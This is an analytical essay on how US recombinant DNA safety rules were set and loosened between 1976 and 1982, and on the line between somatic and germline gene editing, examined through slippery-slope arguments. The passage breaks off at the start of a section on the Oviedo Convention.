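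The people who built the grid knew they were partly guessing. The advisory committee wrote in the guidelines that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known without firm data. It defined only four physical levels because nobody could assess the dangers accurately enough to justify more. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, describes the committee "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". The committee ranked monkeys above birds and birds above frogs because viruses and genes from animals more closely related to us seemed more likely to affect us. But nobody had measured how much the danger differed between grades, and the most heavily restricted experiments were often the ones that could have shown whether the danger was real.

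### What the guidelines could enforce

When NIH (1976) released the guidelines, it applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The original version bound no other research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other agencies had said they would apply the same rules to their own grantees. Companies spending their own money could choose whether to follow the rules.

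NIH's power over researchers came from its grants. A biologist applying for a grant had to estimate the experiment's hazard and state which containment level it required. A biohazards committee at the biologist's institution had to certify the facilities, procedures and training, and recertify them every year. NIH's scientific reviewers then judged the hazard class for themselves. Once work began, the biologist had to report serious accidents and illnesses in writing, and NIH staff inspected the P4 laboratories.

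The local committees did not have to check whether the biologist had chosen the right level, though NIH left them free to do so. Fredrickson recalls that scientists did not want their own institutions second-guessing their experiments and preferred decisions from NIH. They later regretted part of this arrangement, because NIH had to approve every change to a project in advance and did so slowly.

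### Who gave permission

Whether the rules won permission depends on whose permission is meant. Scientists had paused the work themselves in 1974. The first federal bills in Fredrickson's account date from February 1977, two years after the Asilomar conference, where legislation was still mainly a prediction by lawyers.

Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, became public in June 1976, just before NIH issued its guidelines. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of Science for the People, describes long City Council meetings that drew hundreds of people. The council imposed a six-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work and set up a review board of residents with no stake in the research. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a homemaker and an engineer.

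The board heard 75 hours of testimony over four months and decided the research could go ahead under stricter conditions than NIH's. It recommended stronger committees at the universities, monitoring for escaped vectors, local health studies and a biohazards committee for the whole city. The council put the recommendations into an ordinance. A proposal to ban P3 and P4 work indefinitely failed by six votes to five.

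This is permission in the full sense, because a body with the power to stop the work did stop it, then let it resume on condition that laboratories kept to stated limits. NIH's limits alone had not been enough. Because the margin was one vote, the extra conditions may well have decided the matter, though we can't tell from the tally how any councillor would have voted without them.

Fredrickson issued the guidelines without an environmental impact statement, which federal law seemed to require first and which could have taken years. He did so partly because opponents in several towns were threatening to obtain local rules or bans if federal standards did not arrive quickly. He judged that guidelines would serve the public better and would also protect scientists' opportunity to continue experimenting. His own account of the decision, though written afterward, is good evidence that he meant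 the rules to secure permission.

NIH's environmental statement also helped in court. Friends of the Earth sued in 1977 to stop all recombinant research. In a separate case, opponents tried to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. A judge denied an injunction against the experiment in March 1978, finding that the statement, by then complete, had taken "a hard look" at the consequences.

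A bargain is harder to find in Congress, where members submitted twelve bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 and none became law. The bills seriously threatened scientists, who had seen proposals with heavy penalties. But a committee of federal agencies had asked for a statute because nothing else could extend NIH's rules to every laboratory in the country, including private ones. The administration's bill, which Senator Edward Kennedy introduced and then radically revised, grew out of that advice. Such a law would have enforced the rules more widely, so its failure does not mean that legislators gave up a ban because the rules had reassured them.

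Several things worked against a federal statute. Scientists and their organisations lobbied hard against it, and supporters of legislation disagreed about whether it should stop towns from setting stricter rules. At the end of 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, offered an alternative by directing agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over private laboratories. Specialists had also begun to dismiss the idea that K-12 could turn into an epidemic germ. Fredrickson writes that legislators' enthusiasm "cooled progressively" after the scientists' appeals, and he quotes no legislator who gave the guidelines as the reason. The guidelines may have made a statute look less urgent, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence from Cambridge.

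### Caution and control

Fredrickson concludes that "the beginnings were honorable", and the case for this is strong. The scientists raised the alarm about their own work when nobody had been hurt and few outsiders had noticed. Berg gave up an experiment he wanted to do. The 1974 letter asked researchers in a highly competitive field to stop just as the best results were within reach, and publishing it invited the outside regulation they most disliked. Berg and colleagues truthfully gave ignorance as their reason for caution. The rules that followed were expensive and barely changed for two and a half years, until NIH first relaxed them in January 1979. Fredrickson also insists on judging Asilomar by what people knew at the time. By that standard, its defenders cannot cite the absence of accidents since then or the later benefits of the research.

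Critics reply that sincere caution can still keep power in the same hands. Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge board and wrote a history of the dispute, faulted Asilomar for its choice of participants, unclear decision-making, narrow discussion, lack of public participation and control of dissent. The participants had mostly discussed how to stop organisms escaping, a question molecular biologists could plausibly claim to answer. That question left out what people would use genetic engineering for, who would profit and whether anyone should do it at all. Hurlbut, Jasanoff and Saha object to Asilomar on the same ground.

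Park and Thacher also give evidence of the motive. They quote Sidney Udenfriend, who directed the Roche Institute and advised NIH on the research, as fearing "brush fires" if communities helped decide about biohazards. He thought letting non-scientists question DNA work would expose scientists to questions about much else. They also report that most members of the committee that wrote the guidelines already used the techniques or planned to. In Ann Arbor, the University of Michigan held a two-day public forum on its plans for a laboratory only after Susan Wright and other faculty members challenged them in 1976. University committees then approved the research almost unanimously, subject to the NIH guidelines.

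It is fair to criticize the guest list as narrow, but this does not show that the rules were lenient. The most obvious absentees were specialists in infectious disease, who Fredrickson thought would have better understood how unlikely an epidemic from K-12 was. Their presence might well have led to looser rules. Krimsky admitted that opening up the process risked losing control of the issues.

Fear of outsiders and fear of an accident could also lead the scientists to behave the same way. The evening with the lawyers pushed them to reach an agreement, which was restrictive enough that Watson, for one, voted against it.

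The Cambridge board is the best evidence that people other than scientists could have handled the matter. Its members learned the subject in a few months, questioned the experts' assurances and still let the work go ahead. But their assignment covered only immediate risks to public health. They wrote that the research also raised "profound philosophical issues" beyond that assignment, including whether all knowledge is worth pursuing, and asked for a wider public debate on them. Permission in Cambridge therefore rested on a judgment about safety and did not address objections to genetic engineering itself.

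## Whether loosening the recombinant DNA rules was revision or erosion

By the spring of 1982, six years after NIH issued its containment rules, most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* were exempt from them. NIH made the changes openly, and some of the biologists who wanted looser rules had helped organise the Asilomar conference. The dispute is about whether anyone had answered the original worries by the time NIH lifted each restriction.

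### A procedure for changing the rules

NIH said in 1976 that it would revise the guidelines often, but Fredrickson admits that it set no procedure for doing so. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, thinks the lack of a procedure may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the rules. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he suggests that proposals to revise the guidelines may have looked like violations of a code that was supposed to stay fixed. People can lose trust in a bright line this way even when there are good reasons to change it.

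The advisory committee started on a new version of the rules in January 1977, a month before the first federal bill, so it was not simply waiting for Congress to lose interest. But it also started five months before the expert meeting that supplied the main evidence for relaxing the rules, so it wanted to change them before it had that evidence.

The rest of the revision took nearly two years. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983), an NIH official's account, describes two rounds of published drafts and two public hearings. NIH mailed the second draft to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses.

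The new guidelines, issued in December 1978, lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those that NIH considered least hazardous. They also gave outsiders more of a say. The advisory committee, which had begun with 14 scientists, grew to 25 voting members, and at least six had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local biosafety committee had to include two people from outside the institution.

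Anyone could now propose an amendment. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee debated it in open session and voted, and an NIH official then published a final decision. Fredrickson noted that the procedure allowed for the rules' "eventual elimination when the need passes". NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months.

### From lower containment to exemption

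The most important changes concerned K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. About 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used it as the host, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). The table shows how the rules applied to a biologist who wants to clone fragments of monkey DNA in K-12. The 1976 rules treated this as one of the most hazardous experiments they permitted.

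| Edition | What the biologist had to do |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | Use a P4 laboratory and a weakened host, with NIH's approval |
| December 1978 | Use less containment than in 1976 |
| January 1980 | Use an ordinary laboratory (P1) and notify the local committee |
| November 1980 | Much the same, as the main reductions concerned other hosts |
| July 1981 | Nothing, because the experiment was exempt |
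| April 1982 | Nothing |

The advisory committee had voted in September 1979 to exempt most K-12 work even from local registration. NIH's director was more cautious than the committee, and the January 1980 rules kept the registration requirement. The full exemption followed eighteen months later, after representatives of the local biosafety committees wrote to ask for changes. It still stands. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines for Research* (2026) lists K-12 cloning as exempt unless the DNA comes from microbes in the two most dangerous of NIH's four risk groups.

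Companies benefited as well. No law required them to ask NIH before exceeding its 10-litre limit on cultures, but several asked anyway, and NIH let them use larger cultures to make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

Not every change loosened control. According to the National Academies, the guidelines expanded from laboratory research to cover large-scale production, gene therapy and releases into the environment. NIH also punished at least one serious breach. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. Walters recounts that NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and restricted new ones for three years.

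### The attempt to make the rules voluntary

In April 1981 the committee considered a proposal to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code of good laboratory practice. It came from David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, and the biologist Allan Campbell. The proposal would have lowered containment for most experiments and kept the list of prohibited ones, but it would have removed every penalty for ignoring the rules, so a biologist could have cloned a forbidden toxin gene without risking a grant.

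The committee referred the proposal to a working group under Susan Gottesman, which did not agree that the rules should become voluntary. In September Baltimore offered a compromise, which the committee amended into its own proposal. That proposal dropped the prohibitions too, leaving only warnings against cloning toxin genes or giving microbes drug resistance they did not already have.

Gottesman then published an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still required some experiments to be approved in advance, by NIH or a local committee. In February 1982 the NIH advisory committee chose Gottesman's version by 17 votes to 3, and NIH issued it in April. The vote shows that the new procedure could stop a change as well as approve one, even when a leading scientist had asked for it.

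### What the experts at Falmouth agreed on

The main evidence for relaxation came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. The participants included the infectious disease specialists whose absence from Asilomar Fredrickson had regretted. They considered whether a recombinant gene could turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic germ. Talbot reports a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it a pathogen.

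To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the gut, attach there, damage the person and spread to somebody else. Each step depends on several genes, and K-12 had lost some of the necessary traits during decades in laboratories. A typical recombinant experiment added one gene or less to a bacterium that already had thousands. Researchers had also tried to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria, and had failed. The chance that a random fragment of frog or monkey DNA would supply everything K-12 lacked was therefore very small.

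This dealt with the most frightening possibility, an epidemic, but some of the other possible harms did not require one. K-12 could pass its plasmid to hardier gut bacteria before dying out. A laboratory worker could swallow bacteria that made an active hormone or toxin and fall ill without infecting anyone. The Falmouth workshop left questions about survival and gene transfer for later experiments. In NIH-funded tests by Stuart Levy, weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than their designers had predicted. The tests of gene transfer left out anaerobes, which live without oxygen and make up most of the bacteria in the human gut.

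### The polyoma experiments

NIH also tested something close to the accident Paul Berg had feared when he put off his experiment, that bacteria would carry the genes of a tumour virus into someone's gut. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led the work, which opponents had tried to stop in court. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. This made the test demanding, because a tiny dose infects a mouse and antibodies in its blood later reveal the infection.

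The researchers inserted the complete polyoma genome into K-12, using a plasmid in some tests and a bacterial virus called lambda in others. They fed the bacteria to some mice, injected others, and checked their blood for antibodies. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the genome infected no mice by either route. Purified plasmid DNA also infected no mice unless the researchers first cut the viral genome out of it. Injections of lambda material containing two copies of the genome joined end to end infected some mice, but this material was far less infectious than polyoma itself.

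Supporters of relaxation concluded that putting a dangerous virus into bacteria made it much safer. Their opponents pointed to the infected mice as evidence that a bacterial virus could deliver an animal virus's genes to a mammal, which nobody had shown before. Both readings are fair, but the feeding tests matter most for the accident Berg feared, and they were reassuring. Biologists learned little from the mouse infections about bacteria that make hormones or toxins, or about hosts other than K-12.

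The 1978 revision, the first to relax the rules, took effect about two months before Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the mouse results in March 1979. It therefore had to be justified mainly by Falmouth and the other expert meetings, though the mouse results could help justify the changes of 1980 and 1981.

### Wright's case that politics drove the change

Susan Wright, who had challenged the University of Michigan's laboratory plans in 1976, became the leading critic of the idea that the rules simply followed the science. In *Molecular Politics*, a study of policy in the United States and Britain from 1972 to 1982, Wright (1994) argues that much uncertainty about the hazards remained throughout, so the evidence alone could not have determined policy. In a related essay, *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) attributes the outcome to "the exertion of social interests",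 including those of governments, corporations, genetic engineering firms and scientists.

Commercial interests were growing. By 1979 researchers had made bacteria produce human insulin and growth hormone. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living things made in the laboratory. Universities and companies now had money at stake in how fast the research moved, and governments feared that strict rules would send the work abroad. Pressure for deregulation began in the 1970s and increased in the 1980s.

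Britain is a useful comparison because scientists there had access to the same evidence. Its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers, the people an accident would probably have harmed first. Wright finds that British and American policy differed between 1976 and 1978, and connects the difference with the unions' presence. After 1978, concern about international competitiveness and pressure for deregulation overcame the union representatives' reservations, and the two countries' policies became similar again.

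The early difference is good evidence that a committee's membership affects how much risk it accepts. The later convergence is harder to interpret, because it could have come from competition between countries or from the two committees reading the same reports from Falmouth and NIH. Walters says several industrialised countries relaxed their rules roughly in parallel, which fits both explanations.

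Wright's argument also applies to the strict rules. If the evidence in 1978 was too uncertain to require relaxation, the evidence in 1976 was too uncertain to require P4 laboratories for monkey DNA. Fogleman (1987), in *Regulating Science*, cites an account that NIH had told the drafters to show social responsibility and a lack of self-interest. Some of the original strictness may therefore have been meant to impress the public. Removing that part would make people no less safe, although it might betray the trust of those it had reassured.

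Fogleman also reports that relaxing the rules made the public more suspicious that scientists were hiding dangers out of self-interest and because of lucrative deals with industry. One scientist, Novick, admitted being unable to separate the belief that the experiments were safe and could therefore go ahead from the belief that they were safe because one wanted to do them. Scientists' motives can't settle whether an experiment is dangerous, but they are a reason to want someone else to check.

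### The harms that did not appear

Defenders of the relaxation can point to a very good safety record. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years without demonstrating any hazard. The National Academies reported that the alleged hazards had not materialised in research since 1979, and that NIH had gradually lowered containment as knowledge accumulated. Defenders can also point out that NIH published the amendments in advance and that a committee with lay members voted on them at open meetings.

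The record is real evidence about the danger. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harm is roughly 3/*n* (the "rule of three"), or about three in a million after a million trials. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble one another and that someone would notice the harm. A cancer that took twenty years to develop would not have shown up by 1983. The early clones also came from laboratories that followed the stricter rules, so their safety was partly evidence that containment worked.

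Most of this record did not exist when NIH made its decisions. A pilot who skips the fuel check has taken a bad risk even if the plane lands safely. Walters judges Asilomar's caution by what scientists knew in 1975, when they had no firm basis for estimating the harms. The people who later relaxed the rules have to be judged the same way, by whether they had good reasons in 1978 or 1981.

Open voting answers a different objection, that NIH changed the rules behind the public's back.

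### Revision or erosion, step by step

The December 1978 loosening of the recombinant DNA rules was revision rather than erosion. Specialists had examined the worst fear, an epidemic caused by altered E. coli K-12, and given good reasons for thinking it very unlikely. NIH then consulted widely and created a procedure for changing the rules again. Wright correctly notes that uncertainty remained, but the revised guidelines still required substantial containment for many experiments.

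The January 1980 reduction was also mostly revision, and by then the mouse experiments supported it. The evidence for safety was less complete than the earlier evidence against an epidemic, since the survival tests had gone worse than expected and nobody had properly studied transfer to the main gut bacteria. Keeping local registration was a sensible response to these gaps because it left a record of who was doing what.

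In November 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for additional hosts. The Falmouth conference and the polyoma experiments concerned E. coli K-12, so they could not justify this change. NIH had to rely on what microbiologists already knew about each organism, which makes this a weaker example of revision.

The July 1981 exemption was a revision for the risk of epidemics but partly an erosion for the smaller hazards. NIH gave up the remaining local check on most K-12 work without direct answers about gene transfer or bacteria that made active proteins. By then, several years of experience suggested that these hazards were small, and the paperwork was a real burden. But the local committees' request is better evidence that they found the rules burdensome than that anyone had answered those questions.

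The Baltimore-Campbell proposal would have been erosion if NIH had adopted it, because it would have made the rules voluntary while its sponsors still thought some experiments dangerous enough to prohibit. Gottesman's version kept the rules mandatory but replaced the remaining outright bans with case-by-case approval. Nobody had shown that genes for powerful toxins were harmless to clone, so this too was erosion, from a bright line to a standard, although case-by-case review could still protect people. For releases into the environment, where the National Academies saw an open safety question, arguably nobody knew enough to write anything more specific than a standard.

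In June 1982 the committee considered a last request, to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It declined because, according to Johnson, the international convention of 1972 already prohibited such weapons in terms broad enough to cover the new techniques. The refusal was neither revision nor erosion, since the guidelines had contained no such ban. The convention's wording supports the committee's reason, but the convention binds governments, whereas NIH could withdraw money from individual laboratories. A ban in the guidelines would therefore have added a means of enforcement even if it forbade nothing new.

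## The line between body cells and inherited genes, and slippery slopes

NIH's containment rules were meant to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. Gene therapy requires doctors to put altered DNA into a patient, so air locks and weakened bacteria could not address the main worries about it. Scientists who wanted to try it came to accept a different limit, under which they would change genes in a patient's body cells but not in the cells from which children develop.

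### Body cells and germline cells

Somatic cells make up the blood, liver, brain and the rest of the body. If a doctor changes a gene in someone's blood cells, the change disappears when that person dies, if not before. Germline cells are eggs, sperm and the cells that give rise to them, including the cells of a very early embryo. A change in these cells can pass to a child and that child's descendants.

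The division between somatic and germline treatment seemed natural because it matched several moral differences. A patient receiving somatic treatment already exists, can often consent, and is the only person a mistake will injure, while a germline mistake could be passed on to descendants, who cannot consent.

People also described germline editing as changing "the species", which makes its difference from editing body cells sound larger than it usually is. Someone who carries one edited copy of a gene passes it to each child with probability ½. If they have two children, the expected number of carriers in the next generation is 2 × ½ = 1, and it stays at one if the edit does not affect how many children people have. A single edit could harm people who never agreed to it, but it would spread widely only if it helped its carriers reproduce or many parents chose it.

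### From eugenics to gene therapy

In *The Human Gene Editing Debate*, the sociologist John Evans (2020) traces the line to a reaction against eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The Nazis had discredited the coercive, racial version, but some scientists still hoped for a voluntary one. They feared that modern medicine was letting harmful genes accumulate, and they wanted people to be more intelligent and have better characters. After Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, rewriting genes directly seemed possible. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer imagined "the conversion of all of the unfit to the highest genetic level".

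This alarmed geneticists with more modest plans. Bernard Davis complained in *Science* in 1970 that exaggeration about genetics had "already influenced the funding of research". He wanted to concentrate on diseases caused by a single faulty gene and leave aside intelligence and temperament, which depend on many genes. But he saw no need for a germline limit, because changing the germline looked more efficient: nobody would then be born with the disease.

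Others argued for that limit. At a 1971 conference the scientist W. French Anderson used "gene therapy" for any treatment of hereditary disease. The theologian Paul Ramsey, perhaps the fiercest critic of the eugenicists, replied that only an existing body can receive therapy. He preferred "genetic surgery", because nobody can operate on a species. The phrase never caught on, but Ramsey had accepted that doctors could alter the genes of sick individuals. A scientist had already suggested saying "gene therapy" instead of "genetic engineering" to relieve public fear.

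In 1982 a US presidential commission published *Splicing Life*, a report on human genetic engineering. *Beyond the traditional distinctions of genome editing* (Angelioudaki, Badea and colleagues, 2024) says that the report outlined two distinctions that have guided much of the law and ethics since. One is between changes to somatic (body) cells and changes to the germline, which can be inherited. The other is between medical treatment and enhancement. In 1985 the NIH committee that reviewed human genetic engineering said that somatic trials could begin once researchers had met safety and other conditions, but that it would "not at present entertain proposals for germline alterations".

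The line was sharp, but the words "at present" made the commitment to it provisional. European governments went further. *Is selecting better than modifying?* (v. Hammerstein, Eggel and Biller-Andorno, 2019) recounts that in 1982 the Council of Europe asserted a right to inherit genes that nobody has artificially changed. Its Oviedo Convention of 1997 prohibits germline modification in the countries that ratify it.

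In 1990 American doctors made the first approved attempt to treat an inherited disease with gene therapy. The patient had adenosine deaminase deficiency, which leaves people without a working immune system. The doctors removed some of the patient's white blood cells, inserted a healthy version of the defective gene and put the cells back. Evans explains that only a disease this severe could justify the risk of a first trial. Permission soon became more routine. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) gave some human gene-transfer experiments an accelerated review and required only registration for others.

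### Whether the line won permission

Evans writes in *The road to enhancement, via human gene editing, is paved with good intentions* (2018) that people accepted somatic therapy "because they were confident that they had blocked any possible slide". Evans's book more cautiously describes Ramsey as "presumably confident" that the limits would hold, which is a plausible inference about Ramsey's reasons.

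Some evidence supports this. Davis's complaint about funding suggests that geneticists had something to lose. Lunshof (2015), in *Human germ line editing*, notes that worries about the germline were already prominent in debates before the first somatic trials. NIH also announced the permission and the exclusion together. It could refuse to allow a trial, having penalised Martin Cline for an unauthorised one.

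But somatic therapy might have won permission even without the germline limit. Most people readily accept an experimental treatment for someone with a fatal disease, and researchers lost nothing by giving up germline changes while nobody knew how to make them. LeRoy Walters examined 20 policy statements from the 1980s, mostly by governments and religious groups, and found that all of them accepted somatic therapy for disease. They don't show that the germline limit produced this agreement, and Evans points to no bill or vote that the limit prevented. The line probably made approval easier to defend, but the evidence that it was necessary is much weaker than the evidence from the Cambridge council.

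### Logical and causal slopes

Like Ramsey, many people accepted practice A, somatic therapy, but feared that it would lead to practice B, such as parents designing their children. People make this slippery-slope argument in two forms.

The logical form of the slippery slope argument is that there is no principled place to stop. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* describes it for court decisions, where the justification J for decision A would also justify decision B. If relieving suffering justifies altering a sick child's blood cells, it seems to justify altering an embryo that would otherwise develop the same disease. The argument fails if there is a separate reason against B, such as the risk to descendants, or if the real justification for A was narrower than J. The lack of an exact boundary also doesn't make A and B equivalent,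 since people can tell day from night without agreeing on when night falls.

The causal form is a prediction. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, includes every case in which A materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B. It does not matter whether a good distinction between A and B exists, because later voters, judges or legislators may not draw it. Volokh asks how much a person likes A, how much they dislike B, and how likely A is to lead others to support B. They should oppose A if

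[P(B if A) − P(B if not A)] × harm of B > benefit of A.

Suppose Ramsey had valued somatic therapy at 10 units and counted designed children as a loss of 200. If allowing the therapy raised the chance of designed children from 10 to 12 per cent, the added expected loss would be 0.02 × 200 = 4, and the therapy would be worth having. If the chance rose to 20 per cent instead, the added expected loss would be 0.10 × 200 = 20, which is more than the therapy's value. A trusted line between body cells and inherited genes helps by making the increase smaller.

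Schauer, the theorist of rules, pointed out in 1985 that the argument depends entirely on this prediction. If logical possibility were enough, any rule could start a slope. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, gives the example of the federal income tax, which could in theory take all of a person's income. Nobody has an incentive to do that, so the possibility doesn't matter. Refusing a step can also start a slope, since a ban on germline therapy might make it easier to ban embryo testing. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, warns that slope arguments sound suggestive even when the details are vague or absent.

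The two forms can combine. Rizzo and Whitman (2003), in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, observe that actions in law and policy usually need a justification. If decision-makers care strongly about consistency, as judges and academics tend to, a justification that covers both A and B makes B more likely to happen.

### How one step makes the next likelier

Volokh's main illustration is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. The table applies the same mechanisms to gene editing.

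| Mechanism | From gun registration to confiscation | From gene therapy towards designed children |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered cost | The register tells police which houses to search | Somatic research pays for tools that can also edit embryos |
| Changed attitudes | People come to see gun ownership as a privilege | Treated patients make altered genes seem ordinary |
| Tolerance of small changes | Each new rule seems too minor to fight | A regulator adds one more disease at a time to a permitted list |
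| Political power | Fewer people buy guns, so fewer voters defend them | Clinics and families that use germline editing lobby for more of it |
| Political momentum | One victory helps supporters win the next vote | Approval of one germline use makes the next look inevitable |
| Effects of other laws | The register gives police legal grounds for a search | An equality law obliges a clinic that edits for one disease to edit for a similar one |

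Volokh finds only two slippery-slope mechanisms fairly plausible in the gun case, lowered cost and the effects of other laws. For gene editing, lowered cost has the best support, because what researchers learn about altering DNA in one kind of cell often helps them alter it in another. Evans thinks attitudes have clearly changed too, because treating the first patients made it normal to modify a person's genes.

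The record before 2012, when researchers showed that the gene-editing tool CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, does not fit well with a simple causal slope. Somatic trials went on for two decades without anyone moving on to editing babies. Evans attributes this to the fact that the therapy rarely worked and that couples at risk of passing on a disease could usually avoid doing so by testing their embryos. So this period, like the years before 2016 for the fourteen-day limit, provides little evidence about whether the line could restrain anyone.

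### Strong and weak barriers

Evans calls a line meant to stop this kind of slide a barrier, and asks what makes one last. A barrier is weak if it is drawn on a continuous scale. If doctors may help a patient die when the chance of surviving the year is 10 per cent, it is hard to explain why they may not at 11 per cent. A barrier is also weak if it rests on a distinction that doesn't matter morally. Someone who would edit away a predisposition to heart disease can hardly refuse to do the same for breast cancer because heart disease involves dying cells and breast cancer involves multiplying ones.

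A barrier is strong when the things on either side are very different and people's values favour one side and condemn the other. The line between somatic and germline changes seemed to meet both conditions in the 1970s. Treating an individual patient was very different from altering the species, and concerns about safety, equality, human arrogance and God's will all counted against germline changes.

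In the 1980s bioethicists began to describe changes to inherited genes as treatment for sick individuals. Walters argued that correcting a gene once could be more efficient than treating every generation, and that some diseases damage brain cells that somatic therapy might never reach. Under this description, the duty to relieve suffering applied to inherited changes as well as to somatic therapy. Theologians who had defended the line for other reasons were also leaving the debate.

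Embryo testing weakened the line further from about 1990. Doctors test several IVF embryos and transfer one without the disease, so parents influence which genes their descendants inherit. Evans counts this as a germline intervention and says the barrier moved from influencing inherited genes to modifying them, although hardly anyone noticed or defended its new position. That move would be a redefinition, but the scientists of the 1970s had been talking about altering genes. Selecting an embryo doesn't alter any, so the original line probably never forbade it.

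Evans expects modest exceptions to damage a line more than radical proposals do. To accept that parents may choose any trait they like, defenders of the line would have to abandon all their values at once. They give up very little by allowing an exception for a few couples with a dreadful disease, but the same justification then applies on both sides of the line. Evans is theorizing about which limits participants in the ethical debate will keep accepting, and takes no position on which limits are right. Evans treats a barrier as fallen when most participants agree that it has. A legal ban can remain after that, as the ban on inherited edits has in many countries since 2015.

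### Treatment, enhancement and the median

The line between treating disease and enhancing healthy people also looked strong in 1970, because the usual examples were so different. The typical genetic disease was a severe childhood illness caused by one gene, while the typical enhancement was greater intelligence, which involves many. Evans remarks that people find it easier to hold a boundary between one gene and several than between 16 genes and 17.

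Geneticists then found cases that fell between treatment and enhancement. Some genes cause illness late in life or slightly raise the risk of it, and many common diseases turned out to involve several genes. An edit that protects a healthy person from infection, much as a vaccine does, could be either treatment or enhancement. Some philosophers defined disease as a departure from normal human functioning, but many people with dwarfism and many deaf people do not think they have a disease. Anderson, who supported gene therapy, saw the same problem with height. If a lack of growth hormone would leave someone two feet tall, that is presumably a disease, but it is less clear whether it is one if the person would reach four feet, or five.

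Evans suggests a barrier that doesn't rely on the word "disease". Parents could raise a child's genetic prediction for any trait up to the population median, but no further. Evans considers this fair because disadvantaged children could reach the middle, but nobody could buy an advantage.

If five boys' genes predict adult heights of 150, 160, 170, 180 and 190 centimetres, the median is 170. The parents of the two shortest could raise their sons' predicted heights to 170, whether or not a doctor would call a height of 160 centimetres a disease. The other parents could change nothing. Two inspectors with the same predictions and population data would reach the same answer, which makes the median a bright line, unlike "serious disease".

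However, the line would move with each generation. After the edits, the five predictions are 170, 170, 170, 180 and 190. The median is still 170, but the average has risen from 170 to 176. If girls' heights changed in the same way, the next generation's predictions would centre closer to 176, and parents could then edit up to the new median. Evans accepts that the median would creep upwards, and expects modern eugenicists to be pleased. The barrier would limit unfairness between children of the same generation, but it would not address Ramsey's fear that people would redesign humanity.

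It would also require a regulator to approve a way of scoring the thousands of genetic variants that affect height, and to choose the population to compare against. Parents could not give a child better than median protection against heart disease, even though such protection would not make any other child less healthy. Evans (2021) finds in *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing after the fall* that most possible replacements for the germline barrier are too weak.

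### Blurred biology and unexamined reasons

Somatic and germline editing are harder to separate in the body than in a written rule. If a doctor edits an early embryo, the change may reach only some cells, producing a mosaic, a person whose cells differ genetically. If the edited cells do not form eggs or sperm, no child will inherit the change. A somatic treatment that travels through the blood might also reach the ovaries or testes by accident. A ban on "germline editing" could therefore refer to the cells a doctor targets, the cells the doctor alters, or the changes a child inherits.

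Careful drafting deals with much of this. A law can forbid anyone to place an edited embryo in a womb, whichever of its cells carry the edit, and an inspector can check compliance. Accidental changes from somatic therapy are harder to regulate, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that calls for a standard.

A sharp line can also let people support it without examining why. Evans cites an observation that many Christian theologians would not defend the germline limit if they did not fear what lay beyond it. v. Hammerstein and colleagues considered four common objections to germline editing: human dignity, the future child's autonomy and physical integrity, discrimination against disabled people, and slippery slopes. They found no fundamental difference when they applied each objection to embryo testing. Anyone who accepts embryo testing therefore needs another reason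 to reject editing. Safety is the obvious one, but the comparison excluded it by assuming that both methods would become equally safe. Someone could also be consistent by rejecting both.

The line may also protect practices on the permitted side from scrutiny. Angelioudaki and colleagues complain that fears of a future genetic upper class distract from present problems of cost and access. They cite Casgevy, a somatic treatment for sickle cell disease that may cost about US$2 million per patient, even though most people who could benefit probably belong to poorer and disadvantaged communities.

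## How the ban on inherited gene edits has weakened and what still holds it

The ban on inherited gene edits consists of several lines: a moral consensus among people who debate the subject, professional guidelines, rules on public funding, and law. These can change independently, and since 2015 the consensus has loosened considerably while several countries have made their laws stricter.

### What the law forbids

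Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention is the only binding international rule on inherited gene edits. It allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The word "aim" leaves room for somatic treatments that reach the ovaries or testes by accident. About thirty countries have ratified the convention, but Britain never signed it.

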